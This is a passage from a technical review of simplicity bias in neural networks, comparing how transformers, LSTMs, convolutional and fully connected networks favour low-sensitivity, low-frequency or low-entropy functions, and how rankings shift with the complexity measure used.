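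The transformers were less sensitive in every comparison, but the size of the gap varied. On CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 was about 17 times as sensitive as ViT-small. For the large models pretrained on ImageNet, a collection of over a million photographs, the ratio was only 1.8. Whether a network is convolutional is a poor predictor of its sensitivity. The two fully connected networks were only slightly more sensitive than the convolutional one, while DenseNet-121 was more than four times as sensitive as ResNet-18, although both are convolutional.

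ConvMixer is a useful control because it also cuts images into patches but uses convolution instead of attention. Its sensitivity matched ResNet-18's, so working with patches is not enough to explain the transformers' low sensitivity. But spreading the noise over the whole input, instead of confining it to one token, narrowed the gap between architectures.

For text, the noise was larger than the phrase "small perturbation" suggests. Vasudeva and colleagues rescaled the entries of each token's vector to a variance of about 1, then added noise with a variance of 15, so the noise's standard deviation was nearly four times the signal's. This is closer to replacing a word with nonsense than to flipping one bit, though they report similar results with a variance of 4.

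The text results also conflict with earlier ones. Bhattamishra and colleagues trained transformers and LSTMs to classify the sentiment of film reviews, then measured sensitivity by replacing words at random or adding noise to their vectors. Both architectures became more sensitive during training, but the transformers did not end up less sensitive than the LSTMs. The studies used different tasks and models, so it's unclear which difference explains the conflict. So far, the evidence that transformers are less sensitive on text comes from two datasets of sentence pairs.

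### Low sensitivity or a stronger signal

A function that depends on few tokens usually has low sensitivity, so it can be hard to tell which of the two a network prefers. Vasudeva and colleagues separated them with artificial sequences that indicated the label in two ways. A special marker token always matched the label, and among a larger set of ordinary tokens, the majority matched it. They trained a single attention layer from small weights on two versions of the task:

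- With three copies of the marker and a majority of 3 to 2, relying on the marker gives a sensitivity of 0, and relying on the majority gives 0.29.
- With one marker and a majority of 12 to 5, relying on the marker gives 0.03, and relying on the majority gives 0.

The network relied on the marker in the first version and on the majority in the second, so it learned the less sensitive function both times.

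Training from small weights would also favour these choices, because the network at first learns faster from the cue with the larger average of label times input. In the first version, the magnitude of this average is about 2.1 for the marker and 0.18 for the majority. In the second, it is about 0.71 for the marker and 1.1 for the majority. Repeating a cue both makes the network less sensitive to any one token and makes the cue faster to learn, so the experiment can't distinguish between the two explanations.

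### Robustness and flat minima

For functions on bit strings, low sensitivity limits how often noise can change the answer. If each bit flips with probability p, the chance that the answer changes is at most p times the average sensitivity, measured here as the average number of bits that would change the answer if flipped alone. With 1% noise, the parity of four bits out of 40 changes at most 4% of the time, while the bound for a typical random function of 40 bits is 20%.

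Vasudeva and colleagues looked for a similar effect in images by testing their CIFAR-10 models on CIFAR-10-C, a version of the test images with 14 kinds of corruption, including blur, noise and simulated weather. ViTs were more accurate than the convolutional networks on almost all of them. Because the architectures differ in more than sensitivity, the researchers also trained ViTs to be less sensitive, either by adding noisy copies of the training images or by penalizing changes in the output when one patch received noise. Both methods improved accuracy on several corruptions, particularly noise and blur. This is better evidence that lower sensitivity helps, although training on noise would probably help with noisy images in any case.

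The penalty also led to flatter minima, meaning that small random changes to the trained weights had less effect. The average change in the output fell from 39.2 to 9.0, and the share of predictions that changed fell from 53% to 40%. The second measure is more informative, because the first could have fallen simply because the outputs were smaller. Both results compare two ViTs, so they don't show that transformers in general find flatter minima than other networks.

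### The classification token and the gates

Some of the gap between transformers and LSTMs may come from how they compute their output. The transformers on bit strings compute it from the classification token, which gathers information from all positions. An LSTM usually computes it from its state after the last symbol, so recent symbols affect the output more directly. On text, Vasudeva and colleagues found that LSTMs were most sensitive to the last tokens, while RoBERTa was about equally sensitive to all tokens except its classification token. An LSTM that used the average of its states at all positions would be a closer match to the transformers.

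The classification token can't be the whole explanation, because the least sensitive network on CIFAR-10 was ViT-simple, which follows a design that averages over patches instead of using a classification token.

Gates are another possible cause. In the *Neural Redshift* simulations, multiplying internal signals by gates made untrained networks more complex. Attention also multiplies signals, but a two-layer transformer applies it only twice, while an LSTM applies its gates once per symbol, or 20 times on a 20-bit string. The transformer also has residual connections and layer normalization, which lowered complexity or limited the effect of weight size in those simulations.

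Repeated updating of a state may contribute more than gating to the sensitivity of recurrent networks. If gates were the main cause, recurrent networks without them should be less sensitive. But Bhattamishra and colleagues also tested simple tanh recurrent networks, which have no gates, and describe recurrent models in general as more sensitive than transformers.

State-space models, a newer kind of recurrent network, could help to test this because they update their state by a linear rule instead of passing it through a nonlinear function at every step. Neither Kövér and colleagues nor Peters and colleagues compare the sensitivity of state-space models with that of transformers. In 2026, Teney and colleagues still cited the 2022 experiments for the claim that transformers are more biased towards simplicity than LSTMs.

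## How convolution changes which functions are preferred

The architectures compared so far differed mainly in how strongly they favoured simple functions. Convolution can also change which functions a network favours. The cleanest evidence comes from comparing two kinds of network that can compute the same functions and differ only in how their weights combine.

### The same functions, reached through different weights

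In *Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent on Linear Convolutional Networks*, Gunasekar, Lee and colleagues (2018) studied two networks without activation functions. Such a network computes a weighted sum β · x of its inputs, whatever its depth, and the sign of the sum gives the class. One network was fully connected, and the other had convolutional layers whose windows covered the whole input and wrapped around at the ends, followed by a fully connected output layer. Both can produce any list of coefficients β.

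They considered data that some weighted sum classifies without error, and a loss of e^(−y·output) for each example with label y = ±1. Once a network classifies everything correctly, larger weights always reduce this loss further, so the weights grow forever and only their direction settles. In the fully connected network, gradient descent settles on the direction of the β with the smallest sum of squares for which y(β · x) is at least 1 on every example. This is the classifier with the widest margin, and depth makes no difference. In a convolutional network with L layers, counting the output layer, the quantity to minimize is instead

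(Σ_k |β̂_k|^(2/L))^(L/2),

where the β̂_k are the Fourier coefficients of the list β. With two layers this is the sum of their absolute values, which favours a β made of few frequencies. Deeper networks favour such solutions more strongly.

The reason is that gradient descent on this loss tends towards the smallest weights that achieve the required margin. The Fourier transform turns convolution into multiplication, so each β̂_k is a product of L numbers, one from each layer. The sum of their squares is smallest when all L numbers are equally large, and it then equals L·|β̂_k|^(2/L). A convolutional network is therefore a diagonal linear network with frequencies in place of inputs. The survey *On the Implicit Bias in Deep-Learning Algorithms* (2022) presents this result alongside diagonal networks' preference for using few inputs.

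The proof assumes that training drives the loss to zero and that the directions of the weights and gradients converge, as do the phases of the Fourier coefficients. With more than two layers, it guarantees only a stationary point of the penalty, which may not be the minimum. It covers only networks with one output and full-width windows. Gunasekar and colleagues warn that the narrow windows of practical networks can change the bias.

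Initialization scale doesn't appear in the result because training continues without limit, which makes the initial weights negligible. But the architecture matters well before they become negligible. *A Unifying View on Implicit Bias in Training Linear Neural Networks* (2020) plots different paths for fully connected, diagonal and convolutional linear networks that start from the same coefficients.

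### A spike and a constant signal

Consider two lists of four coefficients, the spike (1, 0, 0, 0) and the constant (½, ½, ½, ½). Their squares add up to 1 in both cases, so a fully connected network has no reason to prefer either. Their Fourier coefficients are

β̂_k = ½ Σ_p β_p · e^(−2πi·pk/4), for p and k from 0 to 3.

The factor of ½ makes the transform unitary, so it preserves the sum of squares. The spike's coefficients are ½, ½, ½, ½, and their absolute values add up to 2. The constant's coefficients are 1, 0, 0, 0, which add up to 1. A two-layer convolutional network therefore favours the constant. Each further layer doubles the spike's penalty, to 4 with three layers and 8 with four, while the constant's stays at 1.

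The two architectures can learn different classifiers from a single training example. Suppose the input (1, 1, 0, 0) has the label 1. The fully connected network learns a positive multiple of (½, ½, 0, 0), and the two-layer convolutional network learns a positive multiple of (½, ½, ½, ½). The new input (1, 0, −2, 0) has a dot product of ½ with the first vector and −½ with the second, so the two networks assign it to opposite classes.

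The convolutional network favors functions with few frequencies, but those frequencies can be high. If the training input is (1, −1, 0, 0), it learns a multiple of (½, −½, ½, −½), the fastest oscillation possible with four entries.

"Frequency" here also describes a pattern across the positions of the input, whereas the degree of a Boolean function describes how its output depends on combinations of bits. The two measures can rank the simplicity of functions differently. On inputs of −1 and 1, the spike copies one bit and has an average sensitivity of 1. The constant outputs 1 when at least three of the four bits are 1 (counting ties as the other class) and has an average sensitivity of 1.5. Measured by average sensitivity, convolution favours the more complex of the two.

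### Nearby and distant pixels

In practice, convolutional networks have narrow windows and nonlinear activation functions. When they are very wide and train in the lazy regime, the eigenvalues of their neural tangent kernels show which functions they learn quickly.

Xiao (2021), in *Eigenspace Restructuring*, starts from the fact that how hard a polynomial is for a wide fully connected network to learn depends only on its degree. With d inputs, the network needs about d^r examples to learn a polynomial of degree r. With ten inputs, that is about 100 examples for x₀x₈ and 10,000 for x₆x₇(x₆² − x₇²), even though the second function involves only two neighbouring inputs.

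For a convolutional network, Xiao proved that the eigenvalue of such a function shrinks like d^(−index), where the index has two parts:

- The frequency index is the degree multiplied by a, if each patch in the first layer contains d^a inputs.
- The spatial index measures how far apart the inputs are in the network. Trace the connections from every patch involved up to the output. Each connection into a unit that merges d^b patches adds b, and shared connections count once.

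The number of examples needed is then roughly d^index. The table shows the results of these rules for two convolutional networks. One has two layers, the first taking patches of √d inputs and the second merging √d patches. The other has four layers, each combining d^¼ of its inputs at a time.

| Function | Fully connected | Two convolutional layers | Four convolutional layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Degree 2, inputs in one patch | 2 | 1.5 | 1.25 |
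| Degree 4, inputs in one patch | 4 | 2.5 | 1.75 |
| Product of two distant inputs | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Product of four distant inputs | 4 | 4 | 4 |

With 10,000 inputs, the fully connected network needs on the order of 10¹⁶ examples to learn a degree-4 function of a single patch, while the four-layer convolutional one needs 10⁷. If the function depends on distant inputs, convolution doesn't reduce the number of examples, because each input needs its own path to the output. A network with one convolutional layer and a linear output can't learn products of distant inputs, since it only adds up functions of single patches.

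These exponents hold for very large d and patches that don't overlap, so the example counts are only a rough guide. Xiao also found the predicted pattern in networks of practical size trained with SGD and momentum.

*On the Spectral Bias of Convolutional Neural Tangent and Gaussian Process Kernels* (Geifman, Galun and colleagues, 2022) reaches a similar conclusion for ReLU networks with overlapping windows. The kernels' eigenvalues contain a factor that is large for functions of neighbouring pixels and very small for functions of distant ones. The eigenvalues also fall as frequency rises, so convolutional networks still prefer low frequencies. But how quickly they fall depends on the number of channels per pixel (three in a colour image), not directly on the size of the image. A convolutional network can therefore learn a rapidly varying function of a few nearby pixels much faster than a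 fully connected network can.

Geifman and colleagues use "high-frequency function" to mean a function whose output varies a lot between similar images. Such a function need not be related to fine detail in the images.

### What pooling adds

The preference for nearby pixels in these kernels comes from the narrow windows. Sharing weights across positions, the other defining feature of convolution, contributes nothing to this preference by itself. Xiao notes that a very wide network without pooling has the same kernel whether or not its positions share weights.

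Pooling makes weight sharing matter. Without pooling, the kernel compares each part of one image only with the part at the same position in another image. Global average pooling, which averages the last layer's responses over all positions, makes the kernel compare every part with every other part, so what the network learns about a pattern in one corner carries over to the rest of the image.

However, the network can no longer represent functions that depend on absolute position. With four inputs arranged in a ring, it can learn x₁x₂ + x₂x₃ + x₃x₄ + x₄x₁, but not x₁x₂ alone. The benefit usually outweighs this limitation when the task is to recognize objects that can appear anywhere.

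### Directions that convolutional networks learn easily

Pooling also affects which patterns within an image a network can use. Ortiz-Jiménez, Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues (2020), in *Neural Anisotropy Directions*, tested this with a task that a single unit can solve. They generated 32 × 32 grayscale images of the form

x = y·v + noise,

where y is the label, −1 or 1, and v is a fixed wave pattern of length 1. The noise had a standard deviation of 3 in every direction except v, so in a typical image it was about 96 times as large as the signal. Each dataset used a different wave and had 10,000 training and 10,000 test images.

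Logistic regression, which amounts to training a single unit, classified the test images perfectly for every wave. The convolutional networks VGG, ResNet-18 and DenseNet-121 fitted nearly all their training labels, but even DenseNet-121 generalized for only a few of the waves. When the researchers removed the pooling layers, performance improved overall and became similar across frequencies. Removing pooling increases capacity, so excess capacity alone can't explain the original failure.

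This is partly because pooling mixes frequencies. If a network first averages neighbouring pairs of a one-dimensional signal, slow and fast waves become indistinguishable, and the noise in one obscures the signal in the other. With the same signal and noise levels, the researchers' formula gives a best possible accuracy of 95% for a wave at one eighth of the highest frequency, 63% at half of it, and 50% at the highest frequency, which averaging cancels completely.

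In real networks, convolutional layers before the pooling could filter out the interfering noise. Ortiz-Jiménez and colleagues analysed a simplified linear model in which such a filter can recover every wave equally well. Training is still slower for the waves that pooling weakens, because the noise then dominates the curvature of the loss.

Frequency only partly predicted what each network prefers, so the researchers looked for each architecture's own ranking of directions, which they call neural anisotropy directions. They drew random weights many times, recorded how the output changed when they raised or lowered each pixel by 100, and extracted the directions along which these responses varied most. They needed steps this large, far above the noise level of 3, to get meaningful results. When they repeated the experiment with these directions in place of waves, accuracy fell steadily from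 the top of the ranking to the bottom, which it had not done with frequency. ResNet-18 and DenseNet-121 had the steepest declines, although they were the best of these networks on ordinary photographs.

A network with three fully connected layers of 500 units generalized perfectly for every direction in its own ranking. The researchers proved that a network with a single hidden layer of ReLU units without offsets has no preferred direction. In these experiments, the untrained network predicted what the trained one would learn easily, consistent with the default view, but the prediction was specific to each architecture.

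The noise level in these datasets is extreme. At lower noise the differences shrink, and with enough training images ResNet-18 generalized for every direction tested. Two experiments on CIFAR-10 suggest that the preferences also matter for real images:

- **A planted clue.** The researchers added a faint signal to every training image that gave away its class, then tested ResNet-18 on images without the signal. When the signal lay along the network's most preferred directions, accuracy was very low. When it lay along the least preferred, the network ignored it and generalized almost as well as usual.
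- **Reversed directions.** They rotated the images so that the most preferred direction took the place of the least preferred, and so on down the ranking. The rotation removes no information, and the networks still reached about 0% training error, but their accuracy on new images dropped sharply.

A fully connected network with normally distributed initial weights, trained with plain SGD, would do as well on the rotated images as on the originals, because rotating its first-layer weights in the same way cancels the change without changing their distribution. The drop therefore reflects a match between convolutional architectures and photographs, which supports Teney's suggestion that researchers selected components that happened to suit images.

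### Frequency measurements on recent image models

In *A Modern Look at Simplicity Bias in Image Classification Tasks*, Chang, Wang and Sun (2025) measured frequency preferences in CLIP, a family of OpenAI models that match images with text. They split images into low, middle and high frequency bands and blended one image into another in only one band at a time. To get the model's sensitivity to that band, they added up the changes in its output per unit of change in the image. Their score is the sensitivity to low frequencies divided by the sensitivity to high ones, and they interpreted a higher score as a stronger simplicity bias.

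For most of the study, the researchers tuned one architecture at a time. In the ResNets, they replaced ReLU with a version whose smoothness can be adjusted. In the vision transformer, they multiplied the layer normalization scale by a constant. The table gives the scores after fine-tuning, which is further training on a specific task.

| Model | Change | Score before | Score after |
|---|---|---|---|
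| ResNet-50 | Smoothest activation tested | 1.59 | 2.42 |
| ResNet-101 | Smoothest activation tested | 0.57 | 1.34 |
| ViT-B/16 | Normalization scale × 0.9 | 3.18 | 3.31 |
| ViT-B/16 | Normalization scale × 1.5 | 3.18 | 2.64 |

The scores generally changed in the expected direction, but ResNet-101's dipped from 0.64 to 0.58 at one intermediate setting. Models with higher scores tended to do better on images from unfamiliar sources. Those with lower scores were better at resisting adversarial attacks, which are slight changes made to an image to fool the model.

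From the unmodified models, Chang and colleagues also conclude that the vision transformer has a stronger simplicity bias than the ResNets. Three models are weak evidence about the effect of convolution. The transformer's score is twice ResNet-50's, but ResNet-50's is nearly three times that of ResNet-101, which is also convolutional. The score also depends more on which image details a model uses than on how complicated its function is. For example, a linear classifier with the coefficients (½, −½, ½, −½) responds only to the highest frequency, so it would score zero and count as extremely complex.

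Design choices within a single architecture can shift frequency preferences too. In *Understanding the Implicit Biases of Design Choices for Time Series Foundation Models*, Yu, Maddix and colleagues (2025) compared two versions of Chronos-Bolt, a transformer that forecasts time series. One read the series one value at a time and the other in patches of 16. On signals that combined a slow and a fast wave, the version with patches of 16 largely failed to predict the fast wave.

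## Whether rankings of architectures survive a change of measure

Most comparisons so far rest on one or two measures of complexity, and different groups chose different ones. Depth is a good test of how much the choice of measure matters. Mingard and colleagues proved in 2019 that adding ReLU layers strengthens the bias towards low entropy. Yang and Salman found that depth can increase the share of a network's variance at high degrees. Teney and colleagues saw almost no effect of depth in ReLU networks but a large one in tanh networks. All three findings can be true of the same networks, even though they sound contradictory.

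### Adding layers to a ReLU network

Under the 2019 theorem, each layer added to a very wide ReLU network without offsets lowers the average entropy on any set of inputs, unless every pair of inputs is already perfectly correlated. The result also holds with large offsets, and with small ones once the network has enough layers.

The proof starts from the fact that a ReLU layer raises the correlation between the outputs for any two inputs. Let p be the fraction of inputs with output 1. Because the two outputs are equally likely, the average entropy (using natural logarithms) is

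1 − 2 Σ_{k≥2} E[pᵏ] / (k(k − 1)).

E[pᵏ] is the probability that k inputs picked at random, with repeats allowed, all have output 1. Higher correlations raise this probability for every k, so the entropy falls. (The published proof drops a minus sign in this last step, but the theorem is correct.)

The theorem doesn't cover which inputs receive the rarer output, so measures that depend on this can disagree with entropy. The table gives several measures for very wide ReLU networks without offsets, on seven input bits written as −1 or 1. "Balance" is the average of 4p(1 − p), which, like entropy, is 1 for an even split and 0 for a constant function. A function's average sensitivity is at least its 4p(1 − p), so dividing sensitivity by balance shows how far the networks are above that minimum. The degree columns give shares of the variance of the output before the threshold turns it into a bit.

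| Hidden layers | Balance | Average sensitivity | Sensitivity ÷ balance | Degree 2 | Degree 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 1.73 | 1.7 | 0% | 0% |
| 1 | 0.77 | 1.57 | 2.0 | 15% | 0% |
| 2 | 0.65 | 1.45 | 2.2 | 13% | 2.4% |
| 4 | 0.51 | 1.25 | 2.5 | 9% | 3.4% |
| 32 | 0.14 | 0.45 | 3.2 | 0.6% | 0.6% |
| Uniformly random function | 0.99 | 3.5 | 3.5 | 16% | 27% |

Depth makes these networks simpler by balance or average sensitivity, but more complex by sensitivity relative to balance. A 32-layer network usually gives the same answer for nearly every input, and the exceptions are scattered almost as randomly as in a random function with the same balance. The formulas assume that layers are much wider than the network is deep, so the last ReLU row is only a rough guide to networks of ordinary width.

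The degree columns show the pattern that Yang and Salman described, in which the depth that gives a degree its largest share rises with the degree. The share at degree 2 is highest with one hidden layer, while the share at degree 3 is still rising at four layers. Both are tiny at 32 layers. Yang and Salman used 128 input bits and depths from 1 to 128, and searched for the settings that gave each degree up to 8 its largest share. For higher degrees, the best depth was only slightly better than neighbouring depths.

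They also trained ReLU networks on polynomials of various degrees. The depth with the lowest error again rose with the degree, although at the highest degrees they tried, the error was large at every depth. They conclude that deeper networks learn more complex features, but that beyond some depth, extra layers make a given feature harder to learn. They found an optimal depth on MNIST and CIFAR-10 too.

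The Lempel-Ziv and main Fourier scores in *Neural Redshift* can't detect the effect that the entropy theorem describes, because adding a constant to the output changes neither score. They could in principle detect the growing irregularity in the rest of the output, but deep tanh and sine networks occupy the top of the paper's rescaled range, so a modest change among ReLU networks would be hard to see. The paper's summary table lists depth among the factors that raise complexity but omits the exception for ReLU that the text makes.

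### Depth with other activation functions

For tanh networks, whether depth weakens or strengthens the simplicity bias depends on the other settings. Mingard and colleagues sampled tanh networks on seven-bit inputs. In the chaotic regime without offsets, the bias weakened as they added layers. With very large offsets, which put the network in the ordered regime, the bias remained and constant functions became more probable. They conclude that great depth makes the prior degenerate in both regimes, with no bias in the chaotic regime and too much in the ordered one. The steep rise that Teney and colleagues saw in tanh networks is therefore probably due to large weights rather than to tanh in general.

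The entropy of an erf network without offsets is always 1, so it can't show any effect of depth. But at a weight variance of 4, the network's average sensitivity on seven bits rises from 2.2 with two hidden layers to 3.5, the value for a random function, with 32. Using degree as their measure, Yang and Salman found that depth matters much more for erf than for ReLU.

The choice of measure can also reverse a comparison between activation functions. With small weights and no offsets, an erf network is nearly linear. Its balance is 1 and its average sensitivity is about 1.73, as in the table's first row. A ReLU network with two hidden layers has a balance of 0.65 and a sensitivity of 1.45, so it has the stronger bias by either measure. Dividing sensitivity by balance reverses the order, giving 2.2 for the ReLU network and 1.7 for the erf network, because the ReLU network's simplicity comes mostly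 from its lopsided outputs.

### Bias among equally balanced functions

A network that favoured functions whose outputs are mostly 0s or mostly 1s would compute simpler functions on average, even if it picked at random among functions with the same number of 1s. Mingard and colleagues note that if a function of n bits outputs 1 on T inputs, a formula can list those inputs using at most nT − 1 ANDs and ORs, which is six when n = 7 and T = 1. A very unbalanced function therefore can't be very complex, whereas a balanced one can be simple or complex.

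A bias towards low entropy can make a network look more orderly than it is. A random perceptron with no offset and seven input bits written as 0 or 1 has a 1/64 probability of outputting 0 on all 64 inputs whose last bit is 0. Nearly all of this apparent preference for a tidy pattern comes from the bias towards low entropy. If T, the number of inputs with output 1, were equally likely to take any value from 0 to 127, and those inputs were then chosen at random, the same pattern would appear with probability 1/64.5.

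To test for a separate preference for simple functions, Mingard and colleagues sampled 100 million perceptrons with seven-bit inputs and compared functions with the same T. When T was large enough to allow a wide range of complexities, functions with lower Lempel-Ziv complexity tended to be more probable. The most probable functions with T = 64, which copy one input bit, were also more probable than any function with T = 47, where no function is that simple.

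The threefold preference for copying a bit, in five-bit perceptrons with uniformly distributed weights, comes from a short calculation. With weights between −1 and 1, the perceptron copies its last bit if the last weight is positive, the other four are negative, and the last is larger than the other four combined. The probability of this is

(1/2⁵) · (1/5!) = 1/3,840.

All functions with T = 16 share a total probability of 1/32. Sampling found 370 of them, so their average probability is 1/11,840. The ratio is about three, or slightly more if the sampling missed any functions.

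Writing the five input bits as −1 or 1 gives a cleaner test. Every function the perceptron can compute then outputs 1 on exactly 16 of the 32 inputs (T = 16), so entropy can't explain any difference in probability. The probabilities still varied widely and were related to Lempel-Ziv complexity. At least in a perceptron, then, the bias toward simple functions goes beyond the bias toward unbalanced ones.

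Mingard and colleagues conjecture that this comes from the number of conditions the weights must meet. Every function of a perceptron corresponds to a set of inequalities, such as "the third weight is smaller than the first two combined". Complex functions typically need more of these complicated inequalities, which should leave a smaller region of weights. They worked out the conditions by hand only for small values of T.

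### A short description and maximal sensitivity

A preference for balance could not account for parity, which outputs 1 on exactly half of its inputs. Parity has a short description for any number of input bits. On seven bits, the Lempel-Ziv algorithm splits its 128-bit output string into 13 words, compared with around 20 for a random string of the same length. From three input bits to seven, each added bit doubles the length of the string but adds only two words.

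Parity also has the highest possible average sensitivity and degree. It is simpler than a typical random function by Lempel-Ziv complexity, about as simple by entropy, and more complex by degree and sensitivity. Bhattamishra and colleagues acknowledge part of this disagreement in a footnote, where they note that low sensitivity implies low Kolmogorov complexity but the converse doesn't always hold.

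This affects how to interpret their search for parity in random networks. They found LSTMs that computed five-bit parity, but no transformers that did. The LSTMs have the weaker simplicity bias if simplicity means low sensitivity, but if it means having a short description, the same result is evidence that LSTMs favour at least one simple function that transformers don't.

Kharitonov and Chaabouni (2020) compare recurrent, convolutional and attention models by description length, the number of bits needed to encode a set of labels with a model's help. A model that learns the rule from a few examples can encode the remaining labels in few bits. The score therefore depends on both the model and the dataset, and the ranking of architectures can change with the rule. An LSTM would probably have a shorter description length than a transformer on full parity, which the LSTM learned more easily,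 and a longer one on sparse parity, which the transformer learned more easily.

### Where the measures agree

The measures usually agree on the functions that random networks compute. Teney and colleagues found that four measures were closely correlated across random networks on two-dimensional grids: frequency, order in each of two polynomial families, and Lempel-Ziv complexity. The measures would disagree on a checkerboard, which has the highest possible frequency but compresses to almost nothing. Random weights are very unlikely to produce one. Because the correlation depends on which functions these networks tend to compute, it may not hold for trained networks or unusual architectures. Teney and colleagues also note that different activation functions produce visibly different patterns that none of their measures captures.

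Bhattamishra and colleagues compared average sensitivity with three other measures on seven-bit inputs:

- the size of the smallest formula that joins ANDs of input bits with ORs,
- entropy,
- the fraction of inputs at which flipping some single bit changes the output.

In a sample of 200,000 models with weights between −10 and 10, one to eight layers, and widths from 8 to 768, sensitivity correlated significantly with the other three measures.

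Part of this correlation is automatic. Every bit flip that changes the output links an input with output 1 to an input with output 0, so the probability that a random flip changes the output is at most 2p or 2(1 − p), whichever is smaller. If that probability is one half, at least a quarter of the inputs must have the rarer output, which puts the entropy above 0.8. High sensitivity therefore requires high entropy. The converse is false, since a function that copies one input bit has maximum entropy but low sensitivity.

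A constant function has the lowest possible score on all four measures, so any architecture whose random networks are mostly close to constant will look simple on all of them. Random transformers appear to be mostly close to constant, at least on long bit strings. The agreement between measures therefore adds little independent support for ranking transformers below LSTMs in complexity. A stronger test would compare transformers and LSTMs whose outputs are equally balanced.

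### Writing bits as 0 and 1 or as −1 and 1

Valle Pérez and colleagues encoded input bits as 0 or 1, while Yang and Salman used −1 or 1. This difference could have explained their disagreement, because switching to 0 and 1 works like adding an offset to the first layer and shrinking its weights, which Yang and Salman expected to strengthen the bias towards low-degree functions.

For a perceptron without an offset, the effect is easy to calculate on seven bits:

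| Bits written as | Balance | Average sensitivity | Sensitivity ÷ balance |
|---|---|---|---|
| −1 and 1 | 1.00 | 1.73 | 1.7 |
| 0 and 1 | 0.67 | 1.25 | 1.9 |

Encoding the perceptron's input bits as 0 and 1 lowers its average sensitivity by more than a quarter, but only because the outputs become less balanced. Its sensitivity relative to balance rises slightly. Two studies of the same perceptron could therefore report quite different biases just because they encoded the inputs differently.

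Mingard and colleagues found that as they added hidden ReLU layers, the distribution of T for inputs of −1 and 1 quickly came to resemble the one for inputs of 0 and 1. Yang and Salman repeated their own sampling experiment with inputs of 0 and 1 and got the same pattern. The disagreement over whether simplicity bias is universal therefore comes from the activation function, the weight variance and the depth, not from how the two groups encoded their inputs.
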